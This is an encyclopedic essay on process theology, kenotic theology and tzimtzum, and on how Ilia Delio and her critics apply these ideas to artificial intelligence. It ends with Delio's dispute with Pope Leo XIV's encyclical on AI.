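# Theologians applying process and kenotic thought to artificial intelligence

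## Three accounts of a God who does not control creation

Process theology, kenotic theology and the doctrine of tzimtzum are religious accounts of how God can make a world and leave it some independence. Process theologians follow the English philosopher Alfred North Whitehead and hold that God acts on the world by persuasion. Kenotic theologians, who are Christians, hold that God gives up power or privilege in creating the world; their name comes from the Greek word for emptying. Tzimtzum is a term from Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition, for the contraction or concealment of God that makes room for a world. Most writing on these ideas concerns suffering, freedom and the origin of the universe, but a few theologians have also applied them to artificial intelligence (AI).

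People compare the making of AI with divine creation chiefly because both end in something that acts for itself. Engineers train a modern AI system on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and it can surprise them in new situations. The comparison also draws on Genesis, where God makes human beings in the divine image (*imago Dei*). A person who builds a machine that talks and reasons can seem to be making something in the human image. Some theologians linked technology with creation well before current AI systems existed. In *The Kenosis of the Creator and of the Created Co-Creator*, the Jesuit theologian and physicist Manuel Doncel (2004) borrowed Philip Hefner's description of the human being as a "created co-creator" and argued that if God creates by self-emptying, human technicians ought to work in the same spirit.

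Two terms from AI research recur in writing related to this literature. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend or value. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. The two problems are separate but linked. People can repair a system that has the wrong aims if they can still stop it. Once they cannot, the outcome depends on how well they aligned it beforehand.

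### Process theism

Whitehead (1861–1947) set out his system in the 1920s, mainly in *Process and Reality* (1929). The American philosopher Charles Hartshorne (1897–2000) defended his own version for the rest of the century. Whitehead's world consists of events rather than lasting pieces of matter. Each basic event, or "actual entity", takes account of what came before it and then determines, to some small degree, what it will become. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Theism*, no actual entity wholly determines another, and this applies to God too. God is the supreme creative power among many.

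Whitehead describes divine action as a cycle. God takes in what has just happened in the world, considers it alongside everything that could happen, and offers each new event an aim, which is the best that event could realistically become in its circumstances. Whitehead called this offer a "lure for feeling". Whether the event takes up the aim or falls short of it, the result becomes part of God's experience and the cycle begins again. God therefore shares in what creatures suffer, which is why Whitehead called God "the fellow-sufferer who understands".

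That last point breaks with classical theism, in which nothing outside God makes any difference to God. Process theists think the classical view contradicts itself. If God knows everything and a bird is singing, God knows that it is singing, and would have known something different if it had been silent. So at least one thing in God could have been different, and it depends partly on the bird. Hartshorne kept the classical doctrine for God's existence and character, which never vary, but gave it up for God's actual experience, which changes with the world.

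The claim that God cannot coerce means that God cannot single-handedly bring about another being's decision. Hartshorne argued that nobody can coerce in this technical sense. Suppose God decides to love a certain person, and the person decides to accept that love. The joint outcome is the work of both. If God alone decided that outcome, then God also decided the acceptance, and it was never the person's own. The same argument applies to tyrants, who can imprison people but cannot make their choices for them.

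Ordinary coercion, such as pinning an attacker's arms, raises a separate objection. The philosopher David Basinger argued that force is sometimes a duty, which is why there are police, so a God who could use both force and persuasion would be greater than one who could only persuade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, process theists reply that bodily restraint works on aggregates of entities and is available only to beings with a location inside the universe, which God does not have. Hartshorne was no pacifist and wrote of the Nazi threat that "Freedom must not be free to destroy freedom." A process theist can thus hold that God never forces anyone and that human beings sometimes should. The reply is consistent, but it leaves God unable to physically restrain an attacker, as a strong bystander could.

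Hartshorne held that God decides the laws of nature, which limit creatures' freedom. Barry Whitney, a sympathetic interpreter, calls this a coercive side of divine power because no creature can opt out of the laws. Within those limits, God influences creatures only by invitation, and both God and creatures face real risk.

### Teilhard de Chardin

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French Jesuit and palaeontologist whose main philosophical works appeared only after his death. He thought that as matter evolves into more complex forms, its inner side, or consciousness, becomes richer, leading from matter to life to thought. With human beings, thought spreads around the planet and forms a layer of its own, which he named the noosphere by analogy with the biosphere. He expected this layer to unite into what Doncel describes as a kind of superorganism that enriches its members' individuality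 rather than dissolving it. He believed that a divine centre, Omega, draws evolution towards itself, and he identified Omega with Christ. The Franciscan theologian Ilia Delio bases a case for AI on this scheme.

Scholars increasingly group Teilhard with the process thinkers. Segall (2023) ranks Teilhard and Whitehead as perhaps the leading twentieth-century contributors to process theology, although they did not learn from each other. The Center for Process Studies' *Whitehead & Teilhard* explains that both drew on the French philosopher Henri Bergson and wanted to incorporate the new sciences. Both also attribute some form of inwardness to even the simplest matter, and both hold that God attracts the world forward. But Teilhard thinks evolution converges on a goal, while Whitehead's "creative advance" has no final state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens it to a line that keeps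 growing by tiny segments. A follower of Teilhard therefore has a reason to be confident about where history is going that a follower of Whitehead lacks.

### Kenosis

The word kenosis comes from a hymn in Paul's letter to the Philippians, in which Christ, in the form of God, "emptied himself" (2:7) and took the form of a slave. For most of the church's history, Christians took the verse to be about Christ alone. Nineteenth-century theologians used it to develop a "kenotic theory" of the Incarnation, in which the Son of God laid aside some divine powers to live a human life. Christianity Today's *The Person of Christ* connects the theory's appeal with a wish to make the doctrine more acceptable to a scientific age.

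In the twentieth century theologians extended the idea from Christ to the Creator, a move Doncel credits to the influence of the Jewish doctrine of tzimtzum. The Swiss theologian Emil Brunner wrote in 1952 that God "does not wish to occupy the whole of space Himself", which *Divine Kenotic Creativity* (2024) cites as an early example. The German theologian Jürgen Moltmann went further and adopted the Kabbalistic view that an infinite God had to make room within God before anything finite could exist. By the end of the century some scientists supported the idea too, and the collection *The Work of Love* brought together eleven theologians and scientists who all saw creation as God's loving self-restriction.

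On Doncel's account, God first gives up being the only thing that exists, and then being the only cause of what happens. The laws of nature run their course, and free creatures can act against the divine will. The physicist and priest John Polkinghorne concluded that God wills neither a murder nor a cancer but allows both, in a world with "the ability to be itself". Moltmann and Polkinghorne added that God gives up knowledge of the future, since they thought a settled future would leave creatures no freedom.

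The image of withdrawal has critics, including some sympathetic ones. Christopher Southgate objected to the "questionable spatial metaphor" and its assumption that God and nature compete, so that one can act only where the other does not. *Divine Kenotic Creativity* takes up this objection, keeping the word kenosis but dropping the idea of withdrawal. It proposes that God is at work in every natural process and that God's self-emptying consists in keeping to regular laws. This correction is useful because kenotic writers do not always distinguish restraint from withdrawal.

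### Tzimtzum

Isaac Luria (1534–1572) taught in Safed, in Galilee, and is known mostly through the writings of his disciple Hayyim Vital. In Vital's telling, the light of the infinite God, Ein Sof ("without end"), once filled all reality and left no place for anything else. When God willed to create, God withdrew that light in every direction from a central point. This left a space that held only a faint residue of light.

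A ray of divine light then entered the space and flowed into vessels meant to hold and shape it. The light was too intense for the vessels, and they broke. Sparks scattered and lodged in husks, and the material world formed from the wreckage. The breaking therefore came before the physical universe, as part of God's own unfolding, and no creature caused it. The task of repair, tikkun in Hebrew, falls to people, which gives human action a larger role than it has in most religious systems. In Luria's school, people carry out this repair by recognising the scattered sparks and raising them back towards their source.

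The first step is hard to translate. The historian Christoph Schulte lists "contraction", "retraction", "demarcation", "restraint" and "concentration" as options, according to *Diminished Light?* in the Jewish Review of Books. The choice of word reflects an old dispute over whether to take the story literally. On the literal reading, God's essence is absent from the created world. According to Chabadpedia, an encyclopaedia of the Chabad branch of Hasidism, the Kabbalist Emanuel Chai Ricchi defended this view because the alternative would put God inside base and filthy things. In Ricchi's account, God watches over the world as a king might look at filth through a window.

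On the non-literal reading of tzimtzum, God remains wholly present and only hides. Shneur Zalman of Liady, the founder of Chabad, writes in *Tanya* (1797) that it is "altogether impossible" to take tzimtzum literally, since that would ascribe bodily events to God. The psychologist and philosopher Sanford Drob, in *Tzimtzum (Contraction/Concealment)*, gives a related reason, that space itself begins with the tzimtzum, so there was no space for God to move out of. In Drob's analogy, an infinite mind sees at once that 21/3, 126/18 and 6.72 + 0.28 are all the number 7, while a limited mind takes them for different things. Creation similarly restricts what creatures can know of God without changing God's being.

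There is poor evidence for the claim, common in popular histories, that the Hasidim read tzimtzum non-literally and their opponents, the mitnagdim, read it literally. *Introduction: Seeds of Conflict*, an essay on Chabad's website, traces the dispute to Mediterranean Kabbalists of the late 1600s, before either party existed. In *Bridging the Kabbalistic Gap*, Naor (2016) recounts the forgery of a letter in which Shneur Zalman supposedly reported that the Vilna Gaon, the great authority of the mitnagdim, read tzimtzum literally. The Gaon's disciple Hayim of Volozhin accepted the allegorical reading, according to *The Doctrine of Tzimtzum Shelo Kepshuto and Its Power*.

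The two readings differ on divine power. If God has literally withdrawn, creatures have been left to themselves, whereas if God is only hidden, nothing in God has changed and the world's independence is partly a matter of how things look from inside it. Modern thinkers outside Kabbalah have mostly preferred the idea of withdrawal. *Tsimtsum and Modernity* (Bielik-Robson and Weiss, 2021) collects eighteen studies of the idea's history, from early rabbinic commentary through Luria to Moltmann and the philosopher Hans Jonas, who reworked it after Auschwitz.

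### A God who refrains and a God who cannot

Nearly all writers in these traditions describe a God who does not control creation, but they disagree about whether God could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Whitehead and Hartshorne do not teach divine self-limitation. They held that give-and-take with the world is essential to God, and that God never had total power to give up.

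Open theists, unlike process theists, hold that God could control creation. Their movement, which is largely Evangelical, took its name in the 1990s and teaches that the future is open even for God. Sanders (2015), in *Open theism*, writes that God is omnipotent but "chooses not to exercise tight control over creation". The philosopher Alan Rhoda, in *Open Theism*, includes God's power to intervene unilaterally in his definition of the position, expressly to exclude process theism.

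The American theologian Thomas Jay Oord has done the most to classify these positions and has added one of his own. In *God's Power in Open and Relational Theology*, he distinguishes them by where the limit on God comes from. The table uses his classification, with open theism and voluntary kenosis together in the top row.

| Position | Could God control creatures? | Source of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
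| Open theism; voluntary kenosis | Yes | God's choice, made out of love |
| Appeal to the logic of free will | Not once God has given them freedom | Giving freedom and withholding it at the same time is a contradiction |
| Process theism | No | The structure of reality, in which every being has some power of its own |
| Oord's essential kenosis | No | God's own nature, which is uncontrolling love |

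Tzimtzum is closest to the top row because, in Vital's account, the contraction begins with an act of God's will. On the non-literal reading, though, it is doubtful that God has given up any power.

Polkinghorne, the theologian Nancey Murphy and the cosmologist George Ellis hold the view in the top row, that God voluntarily withholds power out of respect for creatures. Oord rejects this view because of the problem of evil. In *An Open Theology Doctrine of Creation*, Oord (2009) argues that such a God "should at least occasionally become un-self-limited, in the name of love". Oord asks the reader to imagine the rape of someone they know, and a God who could stop it but does not, in order to preserve the overall balance of freedom. Nobody would accept that excuse from a human bystander. The process theologian Tyron Inbody similarly argued that any divine self-limitation can be "self-unlimited",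 meaning that a God who chooses to withhold power could also choose to use it.

Some defenders of voluntary kenosis accept that the limit is reversible and see this as a merit. Doncel explains that Moltmann expects God's self-restriction to end at the close of history, when God will be "all in all" and death and sin will cease. That future does not answer Oord's complaint, which is about those harmed before then.

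Oord does not adopt process theism either. Open theists worry that outside conditions constrain the process God, and Oord wants to avoid this. In essential kenosis, nothing external constrains God, and God did not decide to hold back. God gives freedom because God is loving by nature, and could no more stop than cease to exist. Oord often cites the line in 2 Timothy that God "cannot deny himself". God still chooses how to love, but not whether to love, and Oord allows for miracles as long as creatures cooperate in them. In Oord's work, "kenosis" has come to mean what God always is, a considerable shift from Philippians, where it named something Christ did.

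Rem Edwards, a philosopher in Hartshorne's tradition, departs from the usual process view. He thinks God could have made a universe of uncreative things but chose not to, and he calls this opinion "process heresy". He adopted it because he suspected that a God who can only persuade has too little power to be worth worshipping.

In *God is Love*, the German Catholic theologian Matthias Remenyi raises the same worry about Oord's view. Remenyi grants that essential kenosis clears God of blame for suffering better than the standard defences do. But suffering also makes people hope for a God strong enough to put things right, for the dead as well as the living, and a God who needs creatures to cooperate may not be able to do that. Remenyi's test case is the resurrection of Jesus, which Oord holds involved some cooperation from creatures. Remenyi cannot see how, since a dead man cannot contribute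 anything.

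## Ilia Delio's case that AI is part of evolution

Ilia Delio accepts that God needs creatures to cooperate and builds on that idea, though Remenyi doubted that such a God could put the world right. In her theology, God comes to completion through the evolution of the world, and people help or hinder God by what they choose and make. Because AI is now one of the things people make, she treats it as a new stage of creation, while the Vatican treats it as a tool that needs moral supervision.

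Delio holds doctorates in pharmacology and historical theology, according to Villanova University's notice of *Re-Enchanting the Earth*, her 2020 book on AI and religion. She also founded the Center for Christogenesis, which takes its name from Teilhard's word for the birth of Christ through evolution. Her case for AI, which she makes in the book and in later essays and interviews, has six steps.

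1. Nature has always made technology. Clams grow shells, bees build hives and beavers build dams, so human toolmaking continues a very old habit of living things. The examples are scientific, but classing a shell as technology is a philosophical choice.
2. Technology extends the organism that makes it, as glasses extend the eye and cars extend the feet. This is a metaphysical claim about what a tool is.
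3. AI extends the mind in the same way. This is metaphysical too, though it borrows some support from cognitive science.
4. Evolution moves towards greater complexity and greater consciousness. Delio offers this as science. Biologists can study complexity, but a built-in tendency towards consciousness belongs to metaphysics.
5. God becomes fully actual through that movement. This is a theological claim.
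6. AI therefore belongs to the process by which creation, and God with it, comes to completion. This conclusion is theological and depends on everything before it.

An atheist could accept Delio's claim that AI is a natural extension of the mind, and that claim alone answers the complaint that AI is an alien intrusion into human life. Her hopefulness about AI's place in natural history depends on her further claims that evolution has a direction and that God grows with it.

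### Technology as an extension of life

In *Re-Enchanting the Earth*, Delio starts from the Greek word *techne*, the root of "technology", which she takes to mean bringing out what nature already holds in potential. On this view, a person who makes a knife is doing, with more awareness, what nature does whenever it forms new structures. She then asks whether machine intelligence should be called "artificial". A plastic rose only imitates a rose, but a computer that reasons may carry biological intelligence into a new medium. For support, she points to models of quantum physics in which intelligence is inherent in nature. Few physicists interpret quantum theory that way, but the point about a new medium can be made without it.

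The examples from biology are stronger. In *Too little, too late*, an opinion piece for the National Catholic Reporter, Delio (2025) cites the microbiologist Lynn Margulis, who regarded the shells of clams and snails as a kind of technology in biological form. She also quotes the writer Chip Walter. A seed's hull is not alive, yet people count it as part of the plant, and Walter asks why they should treat an office building or a space shuttle differently. The idea underlying both examples is that of the nineteenth-century German philosopher Ernst Kapp, who held that every human invention extends the human being.

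Delio is right to emphasize that it is hard to say where an organism ends and its equipment begins. But a company can decide to build a different AI system or none at all, and a snail has no such choice about its shell. Moral questions about software start with that choice, so the comparison with shells does not extend to them.

In *AI, Wisdom, and the Awakening Noosphere*, a spring 2026 essay for the Center for Christogenesis, Delio treats AI as the latest in a series of extensions of human abilities. People extended the eye with lenses, the ear with the telephone and the feet with cars and aeroplanes. The mind came last, and she thinks AI unsettles people so much because they had believed the mind made them unique. She draws on the philosopher Andy Clark, who calls human beings "natural-born cyborgs" because their thinking has always extended into tools and surroundings. On this view, writing,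 printing and the internet had already moved part of human thought outside the head, and AI speeds up the process.

It is less clear whether a chatbot extends the mind in this sense. In the original argument for the extended mind, a notebook counts as part of its owner's memory partly because the owner trusts its contents without checking them. In Sounds True's *Ilia Delio*, a podcast interview of June 2026, Delio says she works a lot with the chatbot Claude, calls it a very good friend, and challenges what it tells her, which people do not usually do with their own memory. Yet in the same interview she calls AI a mirror of the human person and denies that it is anything other than the person.

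Delio reconciles these descriptions using an idea from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles. Hayles describes people as parts of larger networks whose full abilities depend on the "splice", the space where human and machine share information. Delio locates the value of talking to a chatbot in that space and says that insights arise there that she had not had before. This is a reasonable account of what a good conversation with a machine can be like, but a splice joins two things, which raises the question of what the machine is.

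### The second axial age and its religion

In *Re-Enchanting the Earth*, Delio argues that religion is the "linchpin" of a future in which AI carries intelligent life forward, and that religion and AI together could restore people's sense of the earth as sacred. The book's ten chapters run from twentieth-century physics to a "church of the planet". Much of the book is a history of human consciousness, and Delio brings AI into it in the fourth chapter.

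Delio takes her historical frame from the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who noticed that new ways of thinking arose separately in Greece, Israel, China, India and Iran during what he called the axial age. According to a summary by Leonard Swidler that she quotes, people before the axial age thought mainly in terms of community and ritual and saw all reality as one. Afterwards they thought about the individual person and inner intention, and they drew a sharp line between this world and a transcendent one. The world religions developed in that setting.

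Delio holds that computers and mass communication have begun a second axial period, a phrase she borrows from Ewert Cousins. In her view, people now live as members of networks, and religions that address separate individuals beneath a separate God no longer fit them. She concedes that the idea of an axial age is controversial and says she uses it as a heuristic, a model that brings out a pattern in events.

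She calls the person of this second period "posthuman". Hayles uses the word for the end of one idea of the human being, the self-contained rational individual of modern Western thought, and not for the end of the human species. Donna Haraway makes a similar point with the cyborg, or "cybernetic organism", a mixture of living body and machine. Haraway uses it to argue that people never had fixed boundaries.

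Delio contrasts both writers with transhumanists such as Nick Bostrom, who hope to improve the individual through technology. She calls the transhumanist dream of downloading brains and living without bodies "shallow AI" and the posthumanist idea of extending bodies into wider relationships "deep AI". She favors what she calls ultrahumanism, a term taken from Teilhard, in which technology helps humanity deepen into a collective consciousness without leaving the body behind.

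Delio brings religion into her argument because people want things from technology that it cannot give. She traces the word "religion" to the Latin *ligare*, to bind, and says religion's function is to bind people to the whole of which they are part. When churches stop doing this, people look to their devices for belonging and ultimate meaning, and some look there for immortality too. A renewed religion could satisfy these longings and give people a shared purpose for the machines they build. Without one, she warns, superintelligent AI may only polarise and alienate people while sea levels rise.

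The religion Delio has in mind would require existing religions to let go of their doctrinal differences and work together for the earth. Marius Dorobantu of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, in his 2021 INTERS review *Ilia Delio, Re-Enchanting the Earth*, objects that her picture of a new shared consciousness hardly considers deep political, economic and religious divisions. He adds that if Delio replied that these divisions will fade as the new age advances, she would sound like the futurists who trust technology to solve everything. He also finds the proposed religion too custom-made and notes that Christ is almost absent from it. A religion designed to meet the needs of networked people may be poorly suited to correcting their desires.

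Dorobantu still admires the book. He thinks it draws many fields into a coherent picture and is convincing about the failings of traditional religion, such as patriarchy and biblical literalism. Elias Kruger, who works in data analytics and founded a project on AI and theology, praises it for a different reason in AI and Faith's review *Ilia Delio's "Re-enchanting the Earth"*. He says religious writers on AI usually begin by separating nature, which God made, from technology, which sinful people made, so they cannot recognise divine action in technology even if it is there. Delio removes this separation, which Kruger regards as groundbreaking.

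Three reviewers remark on how broadly Delio uses the term "AI", though only Dorobantu objects. Betz (2022), in a review also titled *Re-enchanting the Earth*, reports that the term covers electronic devices, social media, robots, anything with chips and most technology. Kruger calls it a synecdoche for technology in general. Dorobantu writes that Delio seldom uses the term in its main sense, the project of building artificial minds, and that different kinds of AI raise different problems.

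The wide definition of AI matters because different steps of Delio's argument are plausible for different technologies. Pacemakers and hearing aids extend the body. The internet and social media connect people, which a noosphere requires. A program that makes its own decisions about a loan or a military target does neither in any obvious way, and it shares the good reputation of the others only because it is also called AI. Dorobantu also points out that if AI is just the technological phase of human evolution, nobody needs to ask whether a machine might become a person in its own right, and whether such a person would need religion. He had expected the book to address that question because of its subtitle, *Why AI Needs Religion*, but it did not.

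Kruger and Betz object instead that the book is too abstract. Kruger says it has little to offer anyone trying to judge whether a particular use of AI helps or harms. Betz finds that Delio's sweeping assumptions often lack examples or evidence. Betz also describes an "almost messianic belief in AI", tempered only by a somewhat unconvincing argument for a global religion. Delio has since written about chatbots and language models, which were not yet in wide use in 2020, but she still discusses few specific cases.

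### Turing and the divided mind

Delio asks why AI appeared when it did. "Technology has always been what nature does in the face of limits," she told Sara Goudarzi in *The church steps into the AI debate*, an interview about the papal encyclical on AI. In the 2020 book, she applies this idea to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped break German codes in the Second World War. She writes that when Turing asked in 1950 whether a machine could think, he was finding new ways for life to go on, as nature does in a crisis.

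In the noosphere essay, Delio makes this case in psychological terms. She says she is haunted by the question of whether AI would have emerged in the same form in a less violent century. By 1950, she suggests, humanity had split mind from heart. She explains the split using the psychologist Carl Jung's idea that people project onto others whatever they refuse to own in themselves. On this account, myth, ritual and living religion once contained people's dark impulses, and when these lost their force, the impulses broke out in gas chambers and racial violence. In her reading, Turing's question was at some deeper level about whether the broken mind could heal through a new medium of communication. She calls AI "an existential choice for survival".

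This account is weak as history. Turing's 1950 paper replaces the question of whether machines think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The paper is not about a wounded civilisation, and Turing had already worked out the theory of a universal computing machine in 1936, before the war began. The war did shape the early computers, since governments paid for machines to break codes and calculate the paths of shells, so a less violent century might well have produced AI later or in another form. But money and military demand are enough to explain that influence, without a collective psyche in search of healing.

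Delio's interpretation is more convincing as a claim about what people now want from AI. She observes that many are looking for wholeness, and in the Sounds True interview she warns that AI can easily become a kind of god that promises it to them. She says they will not find it in a machine. She is therefore less enthusiastic about AI than her critics sometimes suggest.

In the noosphere essay, Delio concludes that the new layer of connected minds will hold together only if love is its organising principle, and that if efficiency organises it instead, technology will deepen the split it was supposed to heal. She expresses this by adding to the "transcendentals", the basic qualities that medieval philosophers ascribed to everything that exists, such as truth and goodness. She proposes that creativity, experience and complexity may be the transcendentals of a noospheric age, but that they need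 a fourth, communion, to hold them together.

Delio's practical conclusions here concern schools more than laboratories. Children born after 2022 will grow up surrounded by AI, and she thinks teachers who treat it mainly as a way to cheat misunderstand what thinking is. She wants education to join knowledge to love, because she believes people who do not learn to know things together will not love together. She does not say how a school would do this or what a developer should do differently.

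### A God who is still becoming

The theology behind Delio's case is older than the writing on AI. Christian theologians have usually distinguished God's inner life from God's dealings with the world, which let them say that God acts in history without changing. Several twentieth-century theologians weakened this distinction. Moltmann, for example, argued that suffering is part of the life of the Trinity. Delio (2018), in *Trinitizing the Universe*, goes further and argues that creation itself is part of the fullness of God's life.

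Delio relies on Teilhard's idea of theogenesis, the birth of God, which he divided into two phases. In the first, God exists as Father, Son and Spirit and needs nothing. In the second, God draws a scattered multiplicity together into a world and becomes involved in it. Teilhard thought that without this second phase, God's being would be full but God's "act of union" would not, because uniting requires something to unite with. He called the result of this union pleromization, the filling of the universe with divine life. Delio concludes that God and the world come into being together, each because of the other.

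Delio illustrates this with the cyborg, which joins organism and machine without reducing to either. Christian doctrine likewise holds that divine and human natures meet in Christ without either absorbing the other, so Delio calls Jesus the exemplary cyborg. The comparison helps to show that mixing natures need not degrade either one. But a brain implant, unlike the incarnation, joins humanity to a product rather than to God, so the comparison cannot show that every mixture is holy.

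Oord sorted theologians by what stops God from controlling creatures. That question hardly arises in Delio's account, because there is no finished God outside the world who might take control. In the 2026 interview she describes God as pure possibility that needs actuality. God draws people towards a fuller life, and becomes alive in them or fails to, depending on what they choose. This is close to Whitehead's God, who offers aims and takes in the results. Delio also softens Teilhard's main difference from Whitehead, the idea that evolution converges on a goal. She says Omega is more like a spiral than a railway terminus, and people are always arriving at it and setting out again.

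Delio has also dropped some of Teilhard's caution. In 2018 she quoted his formula that God is completely other than the world in nature and yet cannot do without it. By 2026 she was saying that what people are and what God is are two sides of the same coin. Dorobantu already saw a slight resemblance to pantheism in the book, and he doubted that many would follow Teilhard as far as theogenesis.

Delio's August 2025 essay, *Too little, too late*, applies this view of God to AI. It responds to the Vatican's guidelines on AI and to *Antiqua et nova*, its January 2025 document on AI and human intelligence. Delio argues that the Vatican works within a "static divine" framework, in which God is complete and self-sufficient and creation needs protection from technological overreach. She contrasts this with a "dynamic divine" framework, in which God achieves reality through evolution, including the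 development of technology. The static framework leads the Vatican to ask how to protect human dignity from AI, whereas Delio would ask how AI takes part in the process by which matter, consciousness and love reach greater complexity and unity.

She makes the same complaint about how the Vatican treats intelligence. *Antiqua et nova* distinguishes human intelligence, which is bodily, relational and open to truth and goodness, from the pattern recognition of machines. Delio grants that this distinction protects people from being valued only for their work. But she suspects it of "categorical fundamentalism", the assumption that present categories capture every possible form of intelligence. She prefers to treat intelligence as a spectrum of capacities that can appear in different systems. She has a good case on this narrower point, since machines now do much that people once thought only a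 human mind could do. The Vatican could reply that it is describing what a person is, which can't be determined from a list of accomplishments.

The contrast between the two questions is less convincing. Asking how AI takes part in the growth of love assumes that it does, but some AI systems may take no part in it or work against it. Protecting human dignity is also no less urgent if God changes. If God depends on what happens to creatures, as process theists believe, then an injury to a person is also an injury to God. The Vatican is not as static as Delio's label implies. She reports in her noosphere essay that *Antiqua et nova* describes technology as part of humanity's collaboration with God in perfecting creation.

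### From natural to good

Even if Delio is right that AI is as natural as a beaver's dam, it does not follow that AI is good, since smallpox is natural too. If everything people make is an extension of biology, then nerve gas is as much an extension of biology as penicillin, and naturalness gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

In 2020 Delio described technology as "ambivalent in value", with everything depending on what people want from it. In *Integral Ecology in an Age of AI*, written for the Center for Christogenesis in May 2025, she says that technology is neither a problem nor a solution, but adds in the same sentence that it is intrinsic to evolution and "functions to optimize life". That phrase implicitly makes technology beneficial by definition, so an invention that shortened lives would have to count as a misuse of technology or a fault in its users.

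Delio blames the users. The same essay blames fearful people who cling to ancient philosophies, and rich people who are afraid of death. Delio (2026), in *Lean Toward What is Being Born*, calls the public alarm about AI "the wrong panic", because she thinks the real crisis is a loss of depth in human life. She is partly right to blame people, since what AI systems do depends partly on the purposes people built them for. But those purposes remain built into the systems whoever uses them. A reader signing as Vik G made this point in a comment on the May 2025 essay, writing that developers make language models from a record of human behaviour that includes racism and misogyny, and build them for profit, using large amounts of energy and water. The reader concluded that such a system "does not have love at its core".

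Delio knows much of this. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* on AI, where she spoke alongside Noreen Herzfeld, she worried that the public had silently let large corporations shape its future. She agreed with Herzfeld that computing consumes a great deal of energy and said that it was "costing the Earth", which sits awkwardly with her hope that AI can help to re-enchant it. She also proposed judging technology, as she does religion, by whether it creates greater unity and more beauty and promotes the good, and love above all.

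These tests are better grounds for judging AI than whether it is natural. Someone who thought AI was wholly artificial could apply the same tests and reach the same verdicts. The claim that technology is part of nature therefore matters less to how AI should be judged than its prominence suggests. It rebuts the objection that AI is wrong merely because it is unnatural, but any further judgement depends on what Delio believes about love.

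### Whether evolution has a direction

Delio's argument depends more on the claim that evolution has a direction, because this lets her present AI as part of a progression toward something. "Evolution is not debatable," she writes in *Too little, too late*, and she adds that complexity is its principal driver. The first statement is true if "evolution" means that living things share ancestors and change over time, but the second does not follow from it. Biologists explain evolution mainly by mutation, natural selection and chance, and treat complexity as a result that appears in some lineages and disappears in others. For example, tapeworms have lost the gut their ancestors had, and cave fish have lost their ancestors' sight.

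The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything on the early earth, and Delio could reasonably ask why. One explanation that requires no inner drive is that life began about as simple as it can be, so variation could only spread towards greater complexity. Some lineages became more complex while most stayed small, and bacteria still vastly outnumber animals. Delio says in the Sounds True interview that scientists are beginning to recognise complexity as a kind of fourth law, alongside natural selection, and some researchers have proposed such laws. If one of them holds up, she will have a real trend to support her case, but it won't be evidence about love, and probably not about consciousness, which nobody knows how to measure in animals like clams.

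Teilhard's claim that evolution converges on a united humanity is stronger still. In the noosphere essay, Delio traces a line of thought from Darwin through Henri Bergson to Teilhard, in which perfectibility is built into evolution. But Bergson, one of her main predecessors, thought that evolution works by splitting apart and never tends towards convergence, the idea that matters most for the noosphere.

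Delio replies to such critics that Teilhard never promised a happy ending. She quotes him in the May 2025 essay: "Not all directions are good for our advance: one alone leads upward". The upward path leads to greater unity and solidarity, and people can miss it. She returns to this in *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, published by the Center for Christogenesis in June 2026 in answer to the papal encyclical. She writes that Teilhard knew the convergence that could produce the noosphere could also produce totalitarianism. Without a centre of love, this convergence would end in the "impersonal domination of the mass".

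The reply shows that Delio is not naively optimistic, but it also changes her argument. The direction of evolution was supposed to give people a reason for confidence about AI, but it can't do so if everything depends on whether they choose love. Her view of God can't provide that confidence either, because a God who needs people to make the right choice cannot also guarantee that they will make it. Her argument now supports only a conditional hope that AI could serve a loving union of humanity if people direct it that way. That is a respectable position, but it doesn't require Teilhard's ideas.

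It also calls for a way to tell the two kinds of convergence apart before it is too late. Unity alone cannot be the test, since totalitarian movements offer it too. *The Earth Groans, AI Grows*, an unsigned 2025 post from the Center for Christogenesis, presents disintegration as the great danger for Teilhard. Domination is the opposite danger, in which a society holds together too tightly, and a remedy for one could easily make the other worse.

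In her 2018 article, Delio cites Teilhard's principle that true union differentiates, so that people joined by love become more themselves. In *The Second Fire*, Delio (2026) describes a similar experience at the edge of the ocean, when she felt a single presence holding everything together and yet each thing seemed more fully itself than before. This principle is a sharper test of AI than unity or beauty. A government that used AI to bring every citizen's opinions into line would clearly fail it. A chatbot that helps millions of people write to one another, but nudges them all towards the same phrases, is harder to judge.

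## The dispute between Delio and the papal encyclical on AI

Delio thinks Pope Leo XIV shares Teilhard's fear that technology could press humanity into a single mass. She and Leo differ over how to prevent this because they disagree about what a human being is.

Pope Leo XIV gave his answer in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), a formal papal teaching letter. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The Vatican released the new letter ten days later. The signing date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI as an upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution.

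Leo's account of the person starts from the belief that God made human beings in the divine image. The legal scholar Anna Su (2026), in *The Pope’s Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, describes the people in this account as embodied, relational and emotional creatures with a conscience, who cannot have these traits without being vulnerable. Leo holds that people love, and open themselves to God, through their limits, not despite them. He therefore rejects the transhumanist hope of escaping weakness and the idea that a human-machine hybrid could cross into "a new evolutionary stage".

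Leo also argues that AI is not a neutral tool, because it carries a view of what a person is. He worries that people will lose work, and that those who turn to chatbots for advice, company or love may stop wanting these from other people. "Our duty in the age of AI," he writes, "is to remain profoundly human." Delio does not address his call to "disarm" AI in her main reply. His guiding images are the biblical tower of Babel, which stands for human overreach, and the rebuilt walls of Jerusalem.

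### "Remain" and "become"

Delio replied within ten days in *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, an essay for the Center for Christogenesis. She thinks the most revealing word in the encyclical is "remain". She takes it to mean holding a position against an advance, which assumes that somebody has already settled what a human being is. In her reading, Leo treats the person as "a finished essence, dignified from outside", and the image of God as a status to defend, whereas she sees it as a process to undergo.

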